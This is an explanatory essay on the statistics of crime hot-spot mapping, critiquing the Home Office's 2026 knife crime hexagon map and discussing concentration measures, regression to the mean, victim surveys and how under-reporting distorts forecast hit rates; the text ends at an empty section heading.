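In April 2026 the Home Office published *Protecting lives, building hope*, a plan to halve knife crime in England and Wales within a decade. It describes a mapping tool that divides the two countries into 1.46 million hexagons, each covering about 0.1 square kilometres. According to the plan, all the knife crime that police recorded between April 2024 and March 2025 fell in under 2.5% of these hexagons. The government is using the map to decide where to spend money on patrols, cameras and youth work.

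The figure is mostly a result of having few offences and a great many hexagons, so it does not prove that knife crime is confined to a few streets.

### What chance alone would give

For the same 12 months, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Crime in England and Wales* (2025), counted 53,047 offences involving a knife or sharp instrument. That is an average of 0.036 per hexagon. Even if no two offences had shared a hexagon, 96.4% of the hexagons would have been empty. If the offences had landed completely at random, a few would have coincided, and the expected share of hexagons with at least one is

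1 − e^(−53,047 / 1,460,000) = 3.6%

So only the drop from 3.6% to 2.5%, not the drop from 100% to 3.6%, is evidence of where knife crime happens. It is weak evidence, because a random scatter over the whole country puts as many stabbings on a moor as in a city centre of the same size. If all the offences had instead fallen at random within the busiest 5% of the land, they would have occupied about 2.6% of the hexagons, which is almost the published figure.

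The share also depends on cell size. If the same offences were scattered at random across the whole country, they would fall in about 30% of one-square-kilometre cells but less than 0.4% of cells of 0.01 square kilometres.

Knife crime is still far from evenly spread. If offences were scattered at random over all the hexagons, about 930 hexagons would have two offences and about 11 would have three or more. The chance of even one hexagon having five would be less than one in a thousand. Yet the colour key on the Home Office's map runs from five offences to 45 or more, and three hexagons it highlights in Birmingham had 19, 18 and 19, each about 500 times the national average. A random scatter within the busiest 5% of the land could not explain those three either, because it would produce around 70 hexagons with five or more offences but none with close to 18.

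Real concentration therefore exists, but the share of occupied hexagons is the wrong statistic for it. A better one is the share of offences that fall in hexagons with many offences, here five or more, and the published figures put an upper limit on this. If 2.5% of the hexagons were occupied, 36,500 hexagons had at least one offence each, which leaves only about 16,500 further offences. A hexagon needs four of these to reach five, so at most about 4,100 hexagons could have done so, and together they could have held no more than 39% of all offences. If the true share occupied was as low as 2%, the limit rises to 56%.

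That is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, a news story from the same month, which says the vast majority of knife crime recurs on the same streets "over and over again". If "over and over" means five times, this was not true in the single year that the 2.5% figure covers. More places would have repeats over a longer period, and according to the plan, knife crime clusters in small areas for several years.

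### What the hexagon map leaves out

According to the plan's footnotes, nobody checked the location data with individual police forces, and readers should treat the headline figure with caution. The Home Office also removed some hexagons with very few incidents from the published maps to protect people's privacy, so a blank hexagon may well have had knife crime. By the same arithmetic as before, if 2.5% of hexagons had any knife crime, at least eight in nine of those had fewer than five offences, too few for the lightest colour in the key.

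The Home Office sensibly chose to leave knife possession, an offence that police discover themselves, out of its headline measure. According to the ONS, police recorded 28,314 possession offences in the year to March 2025, more than half the number of knife crimes in the main count. The plan encourages forces to use stop and search in the worst hexagons. If the map included possession, those searches would find knives and make the same hexagons look worse the following year.

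The remaining offences vary widely. A robbery counts as knife crime if the victim believed the robber had a knife, even if nobody saw one. In Metropolitan Police figures quoted in the plan, robbers injured someone with the knife in 6% of knife robberies, and in 31% the victim never saw a knife. The map gives a hexagon with 20 phone robberies the same colour as one with 20 stabbings, though stabbings are much more likely to kill.

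### The national map planned for 2030

The hexagon map shows past offences, but a forecasting version is planned. In August 2025 the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced a map of England and Wales that would "detect, track and predict" knife crime and other offences, with prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. The first £4 million went to research teams. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that runs the programme, describes four initial projects in *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* They include mapping hot spots, analysing networks of offenders and studying how online behaviour affects street violence.

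The national map was not yet available by April 2026. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) said that the second phase "will develop" it, and the plan to halve knife crime provisionally set aside £15 million over three years for better mapping. The existing map is already being used to direct funding. By November 2026, 18 London boroughs had received a total of more than £8.1 million from a fund for places with concentrated knife crime, according to the Home Office's *‘No Place for Knives’ campaign launches in London hotspots* (2026).

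The April announcement included a target for the pilot schemes that will accompany the map: a 30% cut in the crimes they focus on locally. Neither that announcement nor the launch announcement included a target for the accuracy of the forecasts. Back-testing the forecasts against a plain count of past offences per hexagon would take little work, since the Home Office already has that count.

### Measuring concentration when crimes are few

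In 1989, Lawrence Sherman and colleagues found that all 4,166 robbery calls in Minneapolis came from 2.2% of the city's addresses. They also reported that this share could have been at most 3.6%, even if every call had come from a different address. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016) cite this example in *More Places than Crimes* and remark that the 3.6% maximum makes the 2.2% figure much less spectacular.

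They propose a correction to the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. To calculate it for crime, an analyst ranks the places from most crimes to fewest and plots the cumulative share of crime against the cumulative share of places. If every place had the same number of crimes, the plot would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area above the diagonal. It is 0 when crime is equally spread and close to 1 when one place has all of it. In symbols,

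G = (1 / n) × (2 × Σ i × yᵢ − n − 1)

where n is the number of places, yᵢ is a place's share of the crimes, and i is its rank, counting up from the place with the fewest.

When ten places have one crime each, the Gini coefficient (G) is 0. Deleting every other crime leaves five places with one crime and five with none, which raises G to 0.5 although nothing about the places has changed. Underreporting has a similar effect on police records. If a random half of all offences goes unreported, crime looks more concentrated on the recorded map than it really is.

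The diagonal is the wrong reference line here, because five crimes cannot spread equally over ten places. Bernasco and Steenbeek replace it with a steeper line that shows the most even spread possible. When there are fewer crimes (c) than places (n), the corrected coefficient works out as

G′ = 1 − (n / c) × (1 − G)

For the five crimes in five places, this gives 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, as it should. If one place had three of the five crimes and two others had one each, G would be 0.78 and G′ would be 0.56, so some concentration would remain after the correction.

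The correction has a limit of its own, which shows up if the analyst calculates both versions for crimes that fall at random:

| | Gini | Generalised Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 5 crimes in 10 places, all separate | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 crimes in 10 places, split 3, 1, 1 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 53,047 crimes at random in 1.46 million hexagons | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 200 crimes at random in 400 cells | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The correction works for the knife map. If knife crime were random, the ordinary Gini would still be 0.96, but the generalised Gini would be almost zero. With 200 crimes in 400 cells, however, a random scatter still gives a generalised Gini of 0.35. Chance leaves some cells empty and puts two or three crimes in others, and the generalised Gini includes this variation in its measure of concentration.

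The criminologist David Weisburd found that in eight cities about 1% of street segments had a quarter of the crime and about 5% had half. He called this regularity the law of crime concentration. In *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020) point out that New York has about 120,000 street segments and 300 homicides a year, so 0.25% of segments would account for every homicide even if no two happened on the same segment. They therefore compare the real map with a random one.

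The method randomly assigns the real number of crimes to street segments and finds what share of segments then holds half of them. The gap between that share and the real one measures concentration. In the invented city of 400 cells and 200 crimes, half the crimes fell in 5% of the cells. A random scatter would put half of them in about 14% of the cells, a gap of nine percentage points. Comparing the 5% with the 50% expected from a perfectly equal spread would make the concentration look much stronger.

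Other researchers have tried simpler corrections, such as ignoring places with no crime and measuring concentration among the rest. Chalfin and colleagues find that this reduces the bias but usually leaves much of it, because chance still gives some of the remaining places two crimes and others one. In 2017 John Hipp and Young-An Kim suggested picking the 5% of segments with the most crime in one year and measuring their share of crime in the next. Chalfin and colleagues object that this measures something other than concentration, because the score would be low in a city where crime was tightly clustered but moved every year. This sensitivity to movement is useful to a police force, though, because the score is the hit rate of a forecast that picks the 5% of segments with the highest crime counts the year before.

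Chalfin and colleagues used data from New York, Chicago and Philadelphia and concluded that most types of crime are concentrated, but less than earlier studies reported, and sometimes much less. Weisburd's law held only to a limited degree for robbery and car theft. They also found that crime was least concentrated in the neighbourhoods that had the most of it. A map may therefore narrow the search a lot across a whole city but much less within its most violent district, where it would be most useful.

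### Counts and the number of people

A count of crimes shows where police will find the most offences, but not how dangerous a place is for each person who goes there, because that also depends on how many people go there.

Suppose a city-centre hexagon has 18 knife offences a year, 300 residents and an average of 10,000 people present over the day and night. A hexagon on a housing estate has six offences, 1,200 residents and an average of 1,000 people present. The city centre has three times as many offences, and its rate per resident is 12 times as high, at 60 offences per 1,000 residents against five. But the estate has the higher rate per person present, at six offences per 1,000 people against 1.8.

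The rate per resident is the easiest of the three to calculate, since census figures are free, but also the most misleading. Most victims in a nightlife district live elsewhere, so dividing by its few residents gives a meaningless rate. The Home Office estimates that around a fifth of knife crime happens in town centres, so this problem affects a large share of the knife crime on a map. Other crimes need other denominators, such as homes for burglary and parked vehicles for car theft.

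The count of offences is still the right figure for some purposes, such as deciding where to send a spare patrol car. The car will have more offences within reach in the city centre, whatever the risk to each passer-by. A parent who wants to know whether a teenager is safe walking home needs the rate per person present, preferably for that time of day and with assaults counted separately from phone robberies.

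### Borders, colours and smoothing

Whether a hot spot appears can depend on where the cell borders fall. On a hexagonal grid, three cells meet at every corner. Suppose a station entrance stands on one of these corners and has nine robberies a year around it, three in each hexagon. On a map that shades only cells with five or more robberies, all three hexagons are blank. The Home Office's hexagons have sides of a little under 200 metres, so moving the grid by that distance could put the station in the middle of one hexagon containing all nine robberies. An analyst can test for this effect by redrawing the map on several shifted grids and trusting only the hot spots that appear on most of them.

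Borders that change between years cause a different error. If a police force moves a retail park with 40 thefts a year from one beat to another, the annual count falls by 40 in the first beat and rises by 40 in the second, even though thefts at the park haven't changed. Recounting both years inside the same borders corrects this, but is possible only if the force kept the original coordinates of the crimes.

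Colour classes matter because most readers remember the red patches and not the numbers behind them. Mapping software often puts the same number of cells in each class, so with five classes the top fifth is always red. In a quiet town where no cell had more than three burglaries, a fifth of the cells would still be red. If burglary then doubled in every cell, the map would look the same. Classes with fixed boundaries avoid both problems, but they exaggerate small differences at the cut-offs, so a cell with 45 offences can look quite unlike one with 44. The Home Office warns that the classes on its map are not equal intervals, so one step in colour does not always stand for the same number of offences.

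On a kernel density map, the width of the hill placed over each crime can change which place ranks highest. Suppose ten robberies happened at one street corner, and another 30 are scattered over a district, most of them within 800 metres of its centre. With hills 100 metres wide (one standard deviation), the map peaks at about 159 robberies per square kilometre at the corner and 28 in the district. With hills 500 metres wide, the peaks fall to six at the corner and 12 in the district, so the district ranks higher. Both maps are valid. The narrow hills suit a police force deciding where to park a patrol car, and the wide ones suit a council choosing which district gets a youth centre. Readers need to know the width to tell which kind of decision a map suits.

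### Where the coordinates come from

When a record has no usable location, some computer systems fill in a default, such as the police station or the middle of the town. A few of these records can create a hot spot. If a force records 1,500 knife offences a year and 2% of them get the headquarters' address, one hexagon gains 30 offences that happened elsewhere, and it would be darker on the national map than the three Birmingham hexagons. The Home Office could have caught this sort of error by checking locations with each force.

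Default coordinates are fairly easy to find. The analyst lists the exact coordinates that occur most often and looks up what stands there. A shopping centre is plausible at the top of the list, but a police station with dozens of robberies or a field at the exact centre of a postcode district is not.

Masking is harder to undo, because publishers do it deliberately to hide victims' addresses. They usually move each crime to the nearest of a fixed set of points or shift it by a random distance. The smaller the cells, the more crimes end up in the wrong one. If a publisher moved every crime 100 metres in a random direction, about 35% would land in a different hexagon on the Home Office's grid. In the 250-foot squares that Portland's contest allowed, virtually all would change cell. Anyone who tests a forecast on masked data should use cells several times wider than the shift, or ask the police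 force for the original coordinates.

### After a bad year

The places with the most crime on a map tend to have less the following year, even if nobody intervenes, because some of them had unusually high crime in the year mapped. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Its size can be estimated. Let m be the average count per cell in a year, V the variance of the cells' underlying rates, and x a cell's average yearly count over T years. A reasonable forecast for the cell's next year is

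m + w × (x − m), where w = V / (V + m / T)

Suppose the cells average two offences a year, V is 4, and one cell had 14 offences last year. Then w is 4 / 6, or 0.67, and the forecast is 10. We should expect offences in that cell to fall by 29% even if policing doesn't change. If the cell had averaged 14 offences a year over three years, w would be 0.86 and the forecast 12.3, a fall of only 12%, because chance affects a three-year average less.

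These numbers are invented, but the pilots that aim for a 30% cut in crime could face the same problem. If organisers pick the hexagons with the most offences in one year and use that same year as the baseline, recorded crime could fall by a large part of the 30% even if the pilot has no effect. They can avoid this by picking sites on one year's figures and measuring the change from another year's, or better, by comparing the sites with equally bad ones that get no extra help.

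In 2024 the government set up a taskforce with seven police forces that together recorded most of the country's knife robberies, after their total had risen 14% in a year. The Home Office's *Police recorded knife-enabled robbery offences, to October 2025* gives their totals as 14,111 in the year to June 2023, 16,067 in the year to June 2024 and 13,633 in the year to October 2025. The Home Office reports the last change as a 15% fall. Compared with the year to June 2023, the fall is 3%, so about four fifths of the reported fall only reversed the earlier rise.

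The forces differ a good deal. Avon and Somerset's count rose from 476 to 602 and then fell back to 485, as one would expect from a single bad year. West Midlands' count barely rose, from 2,520 to 2,558, and then fell to 1,737, a drop that regression to the mean does not explain.

Later figures also suggest a real improvement. The Home Office's *Knife robberies down by more than a fifth* puts knife robberies in the seven areas at 12,633 by March 2026, about 10% below the 2023 level. Meanwhile, the rest of the country stayed roughly level, at between 6,800 and 6,900 a year. So something probably did change in the seven areas, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the change was due to the taskforce. The seven areas were chosen after a bad year, so their numbers were more likely than those elsewhere to fall even without it.

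### Lasting and passing risk

A year's total also doesn't show when the crimes happened. Suppose one cell has a robbery every month outside the same badly lit underpass, and another has 12 robberies in three weeks of February, all by two men whom police arrested in March. Both cells show 12 and get the same colour, even though the danger in the second had passed before anyone drew the map. A new street light might help for years in the first.

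Age makes this worse, because the offences on the Home Office's map were between one and two years old when the plan came out. That hardly matters for an underpass or a row of late-night bars, but it means the map can't be used as a guide to any current series of offences.

How much of the risk lasts varies and has to be measured from data. Chalfin and colleagues summarise earlier studies that followed street segments over many years. Most segments kept a stable level of crime, but for some types of crime the segments with the most crime, where patrols go, changed considerably. A simple check is to report, next to each cell's total, the number of months in which it had at least one offence. The underpass would show 12 and the February series one.

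An annual crime map does not show when crimes happen, either. A street of nightclubs may be red because of crimes committed between midnight and 4 a.m. on Saturdays and Sundays. An officer who follows the map and patrols the street on a Tuesday morning is unlikely to find any.

In Brixton, south London, the hexagon map picked out two hexagons with a lot of knife crime. It seems to have been useful because local people then investigated what it did not show. According to the plan, police and the council found that the main problem was robbery of mobile phones, identified the junctions where it happened, and found out where people were hiding knives.

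### From a place to a person

A red cell on a crime map describes a place, and the people in it can have very different risks. The plan cites a 2025 survey of nearly 11,000 teenagers by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that researches youth violence. Of those who had carried a weapon, 40% had been victims of serious violence in the past year, compared with 3.3% of those who had never carried one. Two teenagers living next door to each other could therefore differ in risk by a factor of about 12, and a map of offences would not show the difference.

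The same error is more serious when police make it about suspects. In that survey, 1.4% of 13- to 17-year-olds had carried a knife in the past year. Suppose the share among teenagers in a red hexagon were five times as high, at 7%. If officers searched teenagers only because of the hexagon, 93% of those they searched would not have carried a knife all year. The chance of finding a knife on the day of the search would be even lower than 7%. Such searches also fall unequally, with Black people 3.8 times as likely as White people to be stopped and searched, according to the plan.

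The planned national map could further mix information about places with information about people. The government said in 2025 that the map's developers would look at combining the locations of past incidents with criminal records and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". A cell could then turn red because of who lives there, even if it had no recent offences. Neither a resident with no criminal record nor an officer on patrol could tell from the colour why the cell was red.

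## Victim surveys and checks on police recording: how much crime is missing and where

Researchers estimate how much crime is missing from police records by asking people about crimes they have experienced. The United States has run the National Crime Victimization Survey since the early 1970s, and the Crime Survey for England and Wales has figures going back to 1981.

### How a survey counts unreported crime

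Both surveys use a random sample of addresses. Interviewers ask the people living there about crimes they have suffered in the past six months, in the American survey, or the past year, in the English and Welsh one. People who mention a crime then answer further questions, including whether the police came to know about it. Statisticians weight the answers so that the sample represents the whole population.

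Suppose a survey interviews 10,000 households to represent a million. If they mention 150 burglaries and say the police know of 60 of them, the survey estimates 15,000 burglaries and a reporting rate of 40%. Neither figure depends on police records. The American survey also counts a crime as reported if a witness or school official told the police, or if officers were already at the scene.

The table shows the share of offences reported to the police in the United States, from *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025). The last column combines the two years, weighted by the estimated number of offences.

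| | 2023 | 2024 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | 63% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | 57% |
| Burglary and trespassing | 43% | 41% | 42% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% | 41% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 46% | 24% | 34% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Robbery victims probably did not become so much more willing to call the police within a year, even though the change is statistically significant by the usual test. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), which runs the survey, gave half the sample a new questionnaire, so that year's figures come from only half the usual number of interviews. The combined column is probably more reliable for robbery and rape.

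The new questionnaire also produced higher estimates of crime. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives 8.2 million violent offences for 2024 using the new questionnaire, compared with 6.7 million using the old one. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) shows that the difference was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. Car theft is an exception, since owners report most car thefts but the estimate still rose by about 40%. If nobody had reported any of the extra violent offences, the 2024 reporting rate for violence would be 39% instead of 48%. The preliminary 2025 results include no reporting rates, so the 2024 rates are still the latest.

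The ONS estimates that victims or others in England and Wales reported to the police 36% of the offences in its survey for the year to March 2026, excluding fraud and computer misuse. Its annual trend and demographic tables give separate rates for each offence. The 36% is not comparable with the American figures because the two surveys cover different mixes of crime.

### What the surveys leave out

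A survey cannot interview murder victims, so researchers rely on police records for homicide. Both surveys sample home addresses, so they miss people who sleep on the street. The Crime Survey also leaves out tourists, children under 16 and anyone living in a care home, prison or student hall. These gaps matter most for forecasts of city-centre crime, because many victims there are visitors or students.

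Neither survey covers crimes against businesses. Police in England and Wales recorded 507,086 shoplifting offences in the year to March 2026, and household surveys cannot show how many more went unrecorded. According to Asian Trader's *Shoplifting falls 4% but retailers warn crime remains 'far too serious'*, the ONS thinks earlier rises were partly due to better reporting, after police encouraged shops to report every incident. Adepeju and colleagues' forecasts had their highest hit rates for shoplifting.

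Some victims don't tell the interviewer either. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) warns that people often don't disclose sexual and domestic violence in face-to-face interviews at home, so it prefers figures from a section that respondents complete themselves. Many people also refuse to take part. The response rate was 48% in the latest year, though the ONS judges that this had little effect on reliability. In the United States, 53% of eligible households took part in 2025.

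Sample size is the biggest limitation when using victim surveys to check a crime map. The Crime Survey carries out about one interview for every 47 hexagons on the Home Office's knife crime map. Measuring one neighbourhood's reporting rate for burglary to within five percentage points would take a sample of around 370 burglaries. American households suffer about 12 burglaries and trespasses per 1,000 a year. At that rate, a surveyor would need to interview about 31,000 households in the neighbourhood, as many as the Crime Survey interviews in the whole of England and Wales.

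### How much reported crime the police record

Inspectors can measure the recording rate by checking whether a sample of reports to the police led to crime records. The police inspectorate estimated in 2014 that forces in England and Wales were failing to record about 19% of the crimes reported to them. UnHerd (2026) reports that inspectors found forces had correctly recorded 88.3% of rape offences in 2014 and 93% in the 2021–25 audits.

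That improvement alone would raise recorded rape by about 5%, even if the same number of victims came forward. Larger shifts have happened in other offences. The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) compared police records of domestic burglary with the Crime Survey. The ratio of recorded to surveyed burglaries was 0.88 in 2004/5, fell to 0.6 in 2012/13 and later rose to 0.89. The foundation attributes the fall to worsening under-recording, though in some cases police may have recorded a burglary as another offence, such as criminal damage.

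Robbery is a more recent example. In the year to March 2026, recorded robbery of personal property fell by 9%, but total recorded robbery rose by 10%. The ONS attributes the rise mainly to better recording of robberies from businesses, and its figures imply that recorded business robbery rose by more than three quarters. In a back-test trained on the previous year and tested on this one, shopping streets would seem to have become much more dangerous, and the hit rate of a model that had flagged residential streets would fall because of the change in recording.

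### Who reports, and where

Of the personal characteristics in the American survey, age has the most consistent link with reporting. Police heard about 22% of the violent offences against 12- to 17-year-olds in 2024, compared with 58% for people aged 65 or over, and the figures for 2023 were almost the same. A park where teenagers rob each other may therefore look much safer on a police map than it is.

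In Tapp and Coen's figures, police learned of a larger share of violent offences against Black people than against White people, at 51% to 48% in 2024 and 56% to 42% in 2023. Households with incomes under $25,000 also had a higher reporting rate than those with $200,000 or more in both years (56% to 49% in 2024). These results may surprise readers who expect distrust of the police to keep Black and poor victims from reporting.

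Black and poor victims report violence more often partly because a larger share of it is serious, and people are more likely to report serious violence. Rape, robbery and aggravated assault made up about 48% of violent offences against Black people in 2024 and 39% of those against White people. That difference alone would produce a reporting gap of about two percentage points, which is most of the 2024 gap but very little of the 2023 gap. All these group figures have wide margins of error. In the second-lowest income band, for example, the reporting rate fell from 54% to 43% while it rose among the poorest.

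Distrust of the police may still reduce reporting. Some victims do not report crimes because they fear reprisal or believe the police would not or could not help. *Modelling underreported spatio-temporal crime events* (Riascos Villegas, Ñungo and colleagues, 2023) also lists attitudes to the police and past experience of them among the influences that earlier research has documented. A national average for a group cannot show how its members behave in a particular neighbourhood, where one notorious arrest might change whether people report crimes.

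There is less direct evidence on how reporting differs between places. Riascos Villegas and colleagues reproduce results from a 2014 survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce, which covers the city's 19 urban districts. In Usaquén, one of the wealthier districts, 18% of people had been victims of crime, the highest share in the city, but only 13% of victims had reported it. In Usme, a poor district on the southern edge, 9% had been victims and 33% of them had reported it. Reporting also differed among poor districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar, which is also poor, the rate was 17%.

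Multiplying the two figures gives the share of residents who were victims and reported the crime, which is 2.3% in Usaquén and 3.0% in Usme. Usme would therefore appear to have more crime per resident, although Usaquén had twice the share of victims. Usaquén ranks first of the 19 districts by share of victims, but 14th by share of residents who were victims and reported the crime.

These two districts are extremes, and the figures for each are based on few victims. The survey interviews about 9,500 people, or around 500 per district if evenly spread. That would include about 90 victims in Usaquén and 45 in Usme, so the margins of error on the reporting rates would be about 7 and 14 percentage points. Some victims may also have been robbed outside the district where they live, and a forecaster needs to know where the crime happened.

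### What unequal reporting does to a hit rate

If n of a city's N crimes happen in the marked cells, the true hit rate is n/N. Let r be the reporting rate in the marked cells and R the rate in the whole city. If police record everything people report, they will have r × n crimes in the marked cells and R × N in the city, so

recorded hit rate = (r × n) / (R × N) = true hit rate × (r / R)

When police fail to record some reports, r and R should each be the reporting rate multiplied by the recording rate.

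Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes, of which police record 400, a reporting rate of 40%. A forecast marks 5% of the city, and the marked cells have 200 crimes, of which police record 100, a reporting rate of 50%. The forecast catches 25% of recorded crime, for a PAI of 5, but only 20% of all crime, for a true PAI of 4. The true hit rate can also be calculated from the recorded hit rate and the two reporting rates, as 25% × 40 / 50 = 20%.

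Both rates must be averaged over crimes, not cells. In this city, the other 95% of the map has 800 crimes and 300 records, a reporting rate of 37.5%. An analyst who averaged over cells would estimate the citywide reporting rate at 38% and the true hit rate at 19%. The error is small here, but it grows if crime is more concentrated or the rates differ more.

Reporting rates as far apart as those in Bogotá would make a large difference to a forecast's hit rate. The simple average of the reporting rates in the city's 19 districts is about 23%. A forecast there with a recorded hit rate of 25% would have a true hit rate of about 17% if all its marked cells were in Usme, and about 44% if they were all in Usaquén.

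The PAI changes in the same proportion as the hit rate, but the PEI* cannot be corrected as simply, because the missing crimes might also change which cells belong on the best map in hindsight.

If people report the same share of crimes everywhere, r equals R and the expected hit rate doesn't change, but the measured hit rate becomes noisier. With a true hit rate of 20% and 1,000 independent crimes, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. If police hear about only 400 of those crimes, it is 3.9 points. Unlike the hit rate, precision falls even when reporting is equal everywhere, because a marked cell with a single crime counts as a success only if police record that crime.

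Unequal reporting can put the worse of two models ahead. Suppose models A and B each mark 5% of the same city and have no marked cells in common:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes in marked cells | 250 | 200 |
| Reporting rate there | 30% | 50% |
| Recorded crimes there | 75 | 100 |
| True hit rate | 25% | 20% |
| Recorded hit rate | 19% | 25% |

Model A is better, but model B scores higher in the back-test. The citywide rate affects both models equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. The order reverses whenever B's advantage in reporting (50 / 30, or 1.67) is larger than A's advantage in crimes caught (250 / 200, or 1.25). An analyst comparing two real models should therefore look at the cells that only one of them marked and consider whether people there are likely to report crime at different rates.

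A longer test makes this problem worse, because McNemar's test only rules out chance as the reason for B's lead. With these figures, the p-value is about 0.07 after one month. After a year, B leads by 1,200 recorded crimes to 900 and the result is highly significant. A model trained on the same records would also learn to prefer B's cells, which is how unequal reporting misdirects patrols in simulations.

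### Why police records cannot settle the question

Suppose police recorded ten burglaries in a cell last year. There may have been ten burglaries, all reported, or 25 with 40% reported, or 50 with 20% reported. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the records contain only the number of crimes multiplied by the share reported, which fits all three explanations equally well.

Ten years of records would give a more precise estimate of the crime rate multiplied by the share of crimes recorded, but would not separate the two. Monthly variation does not help either. If burglaries follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 50 a year, and each has an independent 20% chance of being recorded, then recorded burglaries also follow a Poisson distribution, with an average of ten. A Poisson average of ten burglaries a year, all of them recorded, would produce exactly the same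 distribution. If the count halves, either crime or the share recorded may have fallen.

A citywide survey helps a little, because it limits how wrong the hit rate can be. If the city's reporting rate is R and the recorded hit rate is H, the true hit rate must lie between H × R and H × R + (1 − R). It is at the lower limit if all the unreported crimes happened outside the marked cells, and at the upper limit if they all happened inside. The combined American rates give these limits for a forecast with a recorded hit rate of 25%, again assuming that police record every report:

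| | Reporting rate | Lowest true hit rate | Highest true hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 74% | 18% | 45% |
| Burglary and trespassing | 42% | 10% | 69% |
| Other theft | 25% | 6% | 81% |

The truth is unlikely to be near either limit, but only evidence about where the missing crimes happened can narrow the range. Given the table, it makes sense to test a new method on car theft first. Recording failures create much less uncertainty than unreported crime does. If police record 93% of reports, a recorded hit rate of 25% means the forecast caught between 23% and 30% of reported crime. With the 2014 estimate of 81%, the range would be 20% to 39%.

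### Estimates for small areas

Where a survey has too few interviews to estimate a neighbourhood's reporting rate directly, statisticians use the whole survey to work out how reporting depends on characteristics such as the victim's age and income, then apply the results to the neighbourhood's mix of people. At the American reporting rates for violence, an area where 60% of offences are against 12- to 17-year-olds and 40% are against people aged 35 to 49 would have an estimated reporting rate of 36%.

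This method assumes that people of the same age and income report crime equally often wherever they live. If people in one neighbourhood report less because they distrust the local police, the estimate will miss it, and this is the kind of difference forecasters most need to know about. The method also needs the victims' ages, which may be quite different from the residents' ages in places with many visitors.

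Official victimization statistics are not yet available for areas nearly as small as a patrol cell. *The Future of the NCVS* describes an American programme that combines models of this kind with larger samples in the 22 most populous states. Even for whole states, each estimate announced in BJS's *Criminal victimization statistics for the 22 largest U.S. states now available* (2025) pools three years of interviews.

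Other methods start from police records and add a theory of reporting. Riascos Villegas and colleagues describe one that estimates the chance that a victim reports a crime from what the victim would gain and lose by doing so, then scales up the records. If the estimated chance is 25%, each recorded crime counts as four. Others predict crime from the make-up of the population and treat part of the shortfall in the records as under-reporting. If a poor area has less recorded crime than the formula predicts, the method may count the difference as unreported crime, even if the area really does have less crime.

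### The Bogotá model

Riascos Villegas and colleagues aimed to estimate crime and under-reporting together, day by day. They divided Bogotá into cells of one square kilometre and assumed that police could visit at most 10% of them each day. They also assumed that officers would learn of every crime that day in the cells they visited, and used only citizens' reports for the rest.

This gives two averages for each cell. If a cell averages two crimes a day when police visit and 0.5 reported crimes a day when they don't, the estimated reporting rate is 0.5 / 2 = 25%. The model avoids the identification problem because the visits provide a second source of information.

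The planner still has to decide which cells to visit. Always choosing those with the most known crime would leave errors elsewhere uncorrected. The researchers treat this as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. Their best-performing algorithm ranks each cell by its estimated crime level plus a bonus:

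score = estimate + √(3 ln t / 2T)

Here t is the number of days so far and T is the number of visits to the cell. The estimate and the score are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the algorithm caps the score at 1. A cell that police have rarely visited gets a large bonus and moves up the list, so the algorithm doesn't exclude it permanently.

In simulations that satisfied all the assumptions, the estimates converged on the correct values. The researchers then tested the method on real data from 2018, treating police records and emergency calls combined as "true" crime. To avoid double counting, they removed one of any two crimes of the same type that were less than 500 metres and less than eight hours apart. They used the emergency calls alone as the incomplete reports. After 1,000 rounds, the estimated share was within 0.2 of the correct value in almost every cell. That is a loose standard,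 since a true reporting rate of 30% could be estimated as 10% or 50%.

This test can show only whether the model finds crimes that are in one official file but missing from the other. A robbery that nobody reported is in neither file. In another test, the researchers used the 2014 survey to simulate unreported crime, but they had to assume the same reporting rate for every cell in a district.

The researchers call it a strong assumption that police learn of every crime where they patrol, and suggest it might hold for some offences in public places. An officer patrolling a square kilometre will not see a burglar climb through a back window. If officers miss half the crimes in the cell with two crimes a day, the model will estimate one crime a day and a reporting rate of 50%, twice the true rate. The estimates will be the same if the officers' presence deters half the crimes.

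### Flagging unusual places

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for finding parts of Mexico City whose crime records have an unusual pattern. The method does not estimate how many crimes are missing. The study used more than 1.8 million crime records, grouped into 1,058 hexagons.

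The researchers built profiles of each hexagon's records, including how crimes were spread over the day and the week. A neural network then learned which hexagons resemble each other, whether or not they are adjacent. The researchers compared each hexagon's profile with a weighted average of the profiles of the hexagons most similar to it. They call the size of the difference the neighbor profile divergence.

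The ranking of hexagons by this score hardly changed when the researchers varied how many similar hexagons they used, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 0.995. The ranking is therefore stable, but the hexagons at the top don't necessarily have a reporting problem. The researchers note that a hexagon might stand out because of a stadium or the way police patrol it, and they recommend using the score only to choose places to investigate with other evidence.

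The method could also miss the simplest kind of under-reporting. If people in one district reported half as many crimes of every type at every hour, the total would fall but the timing and mix of recorded crimes would stay the same. If a group of similar districts under-reported in the same way, comparing them might not reveal it. A police force could use the score to decide where to pay for extra survey interviews, but not to correct a hit rate.

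### Hospital and other outside records

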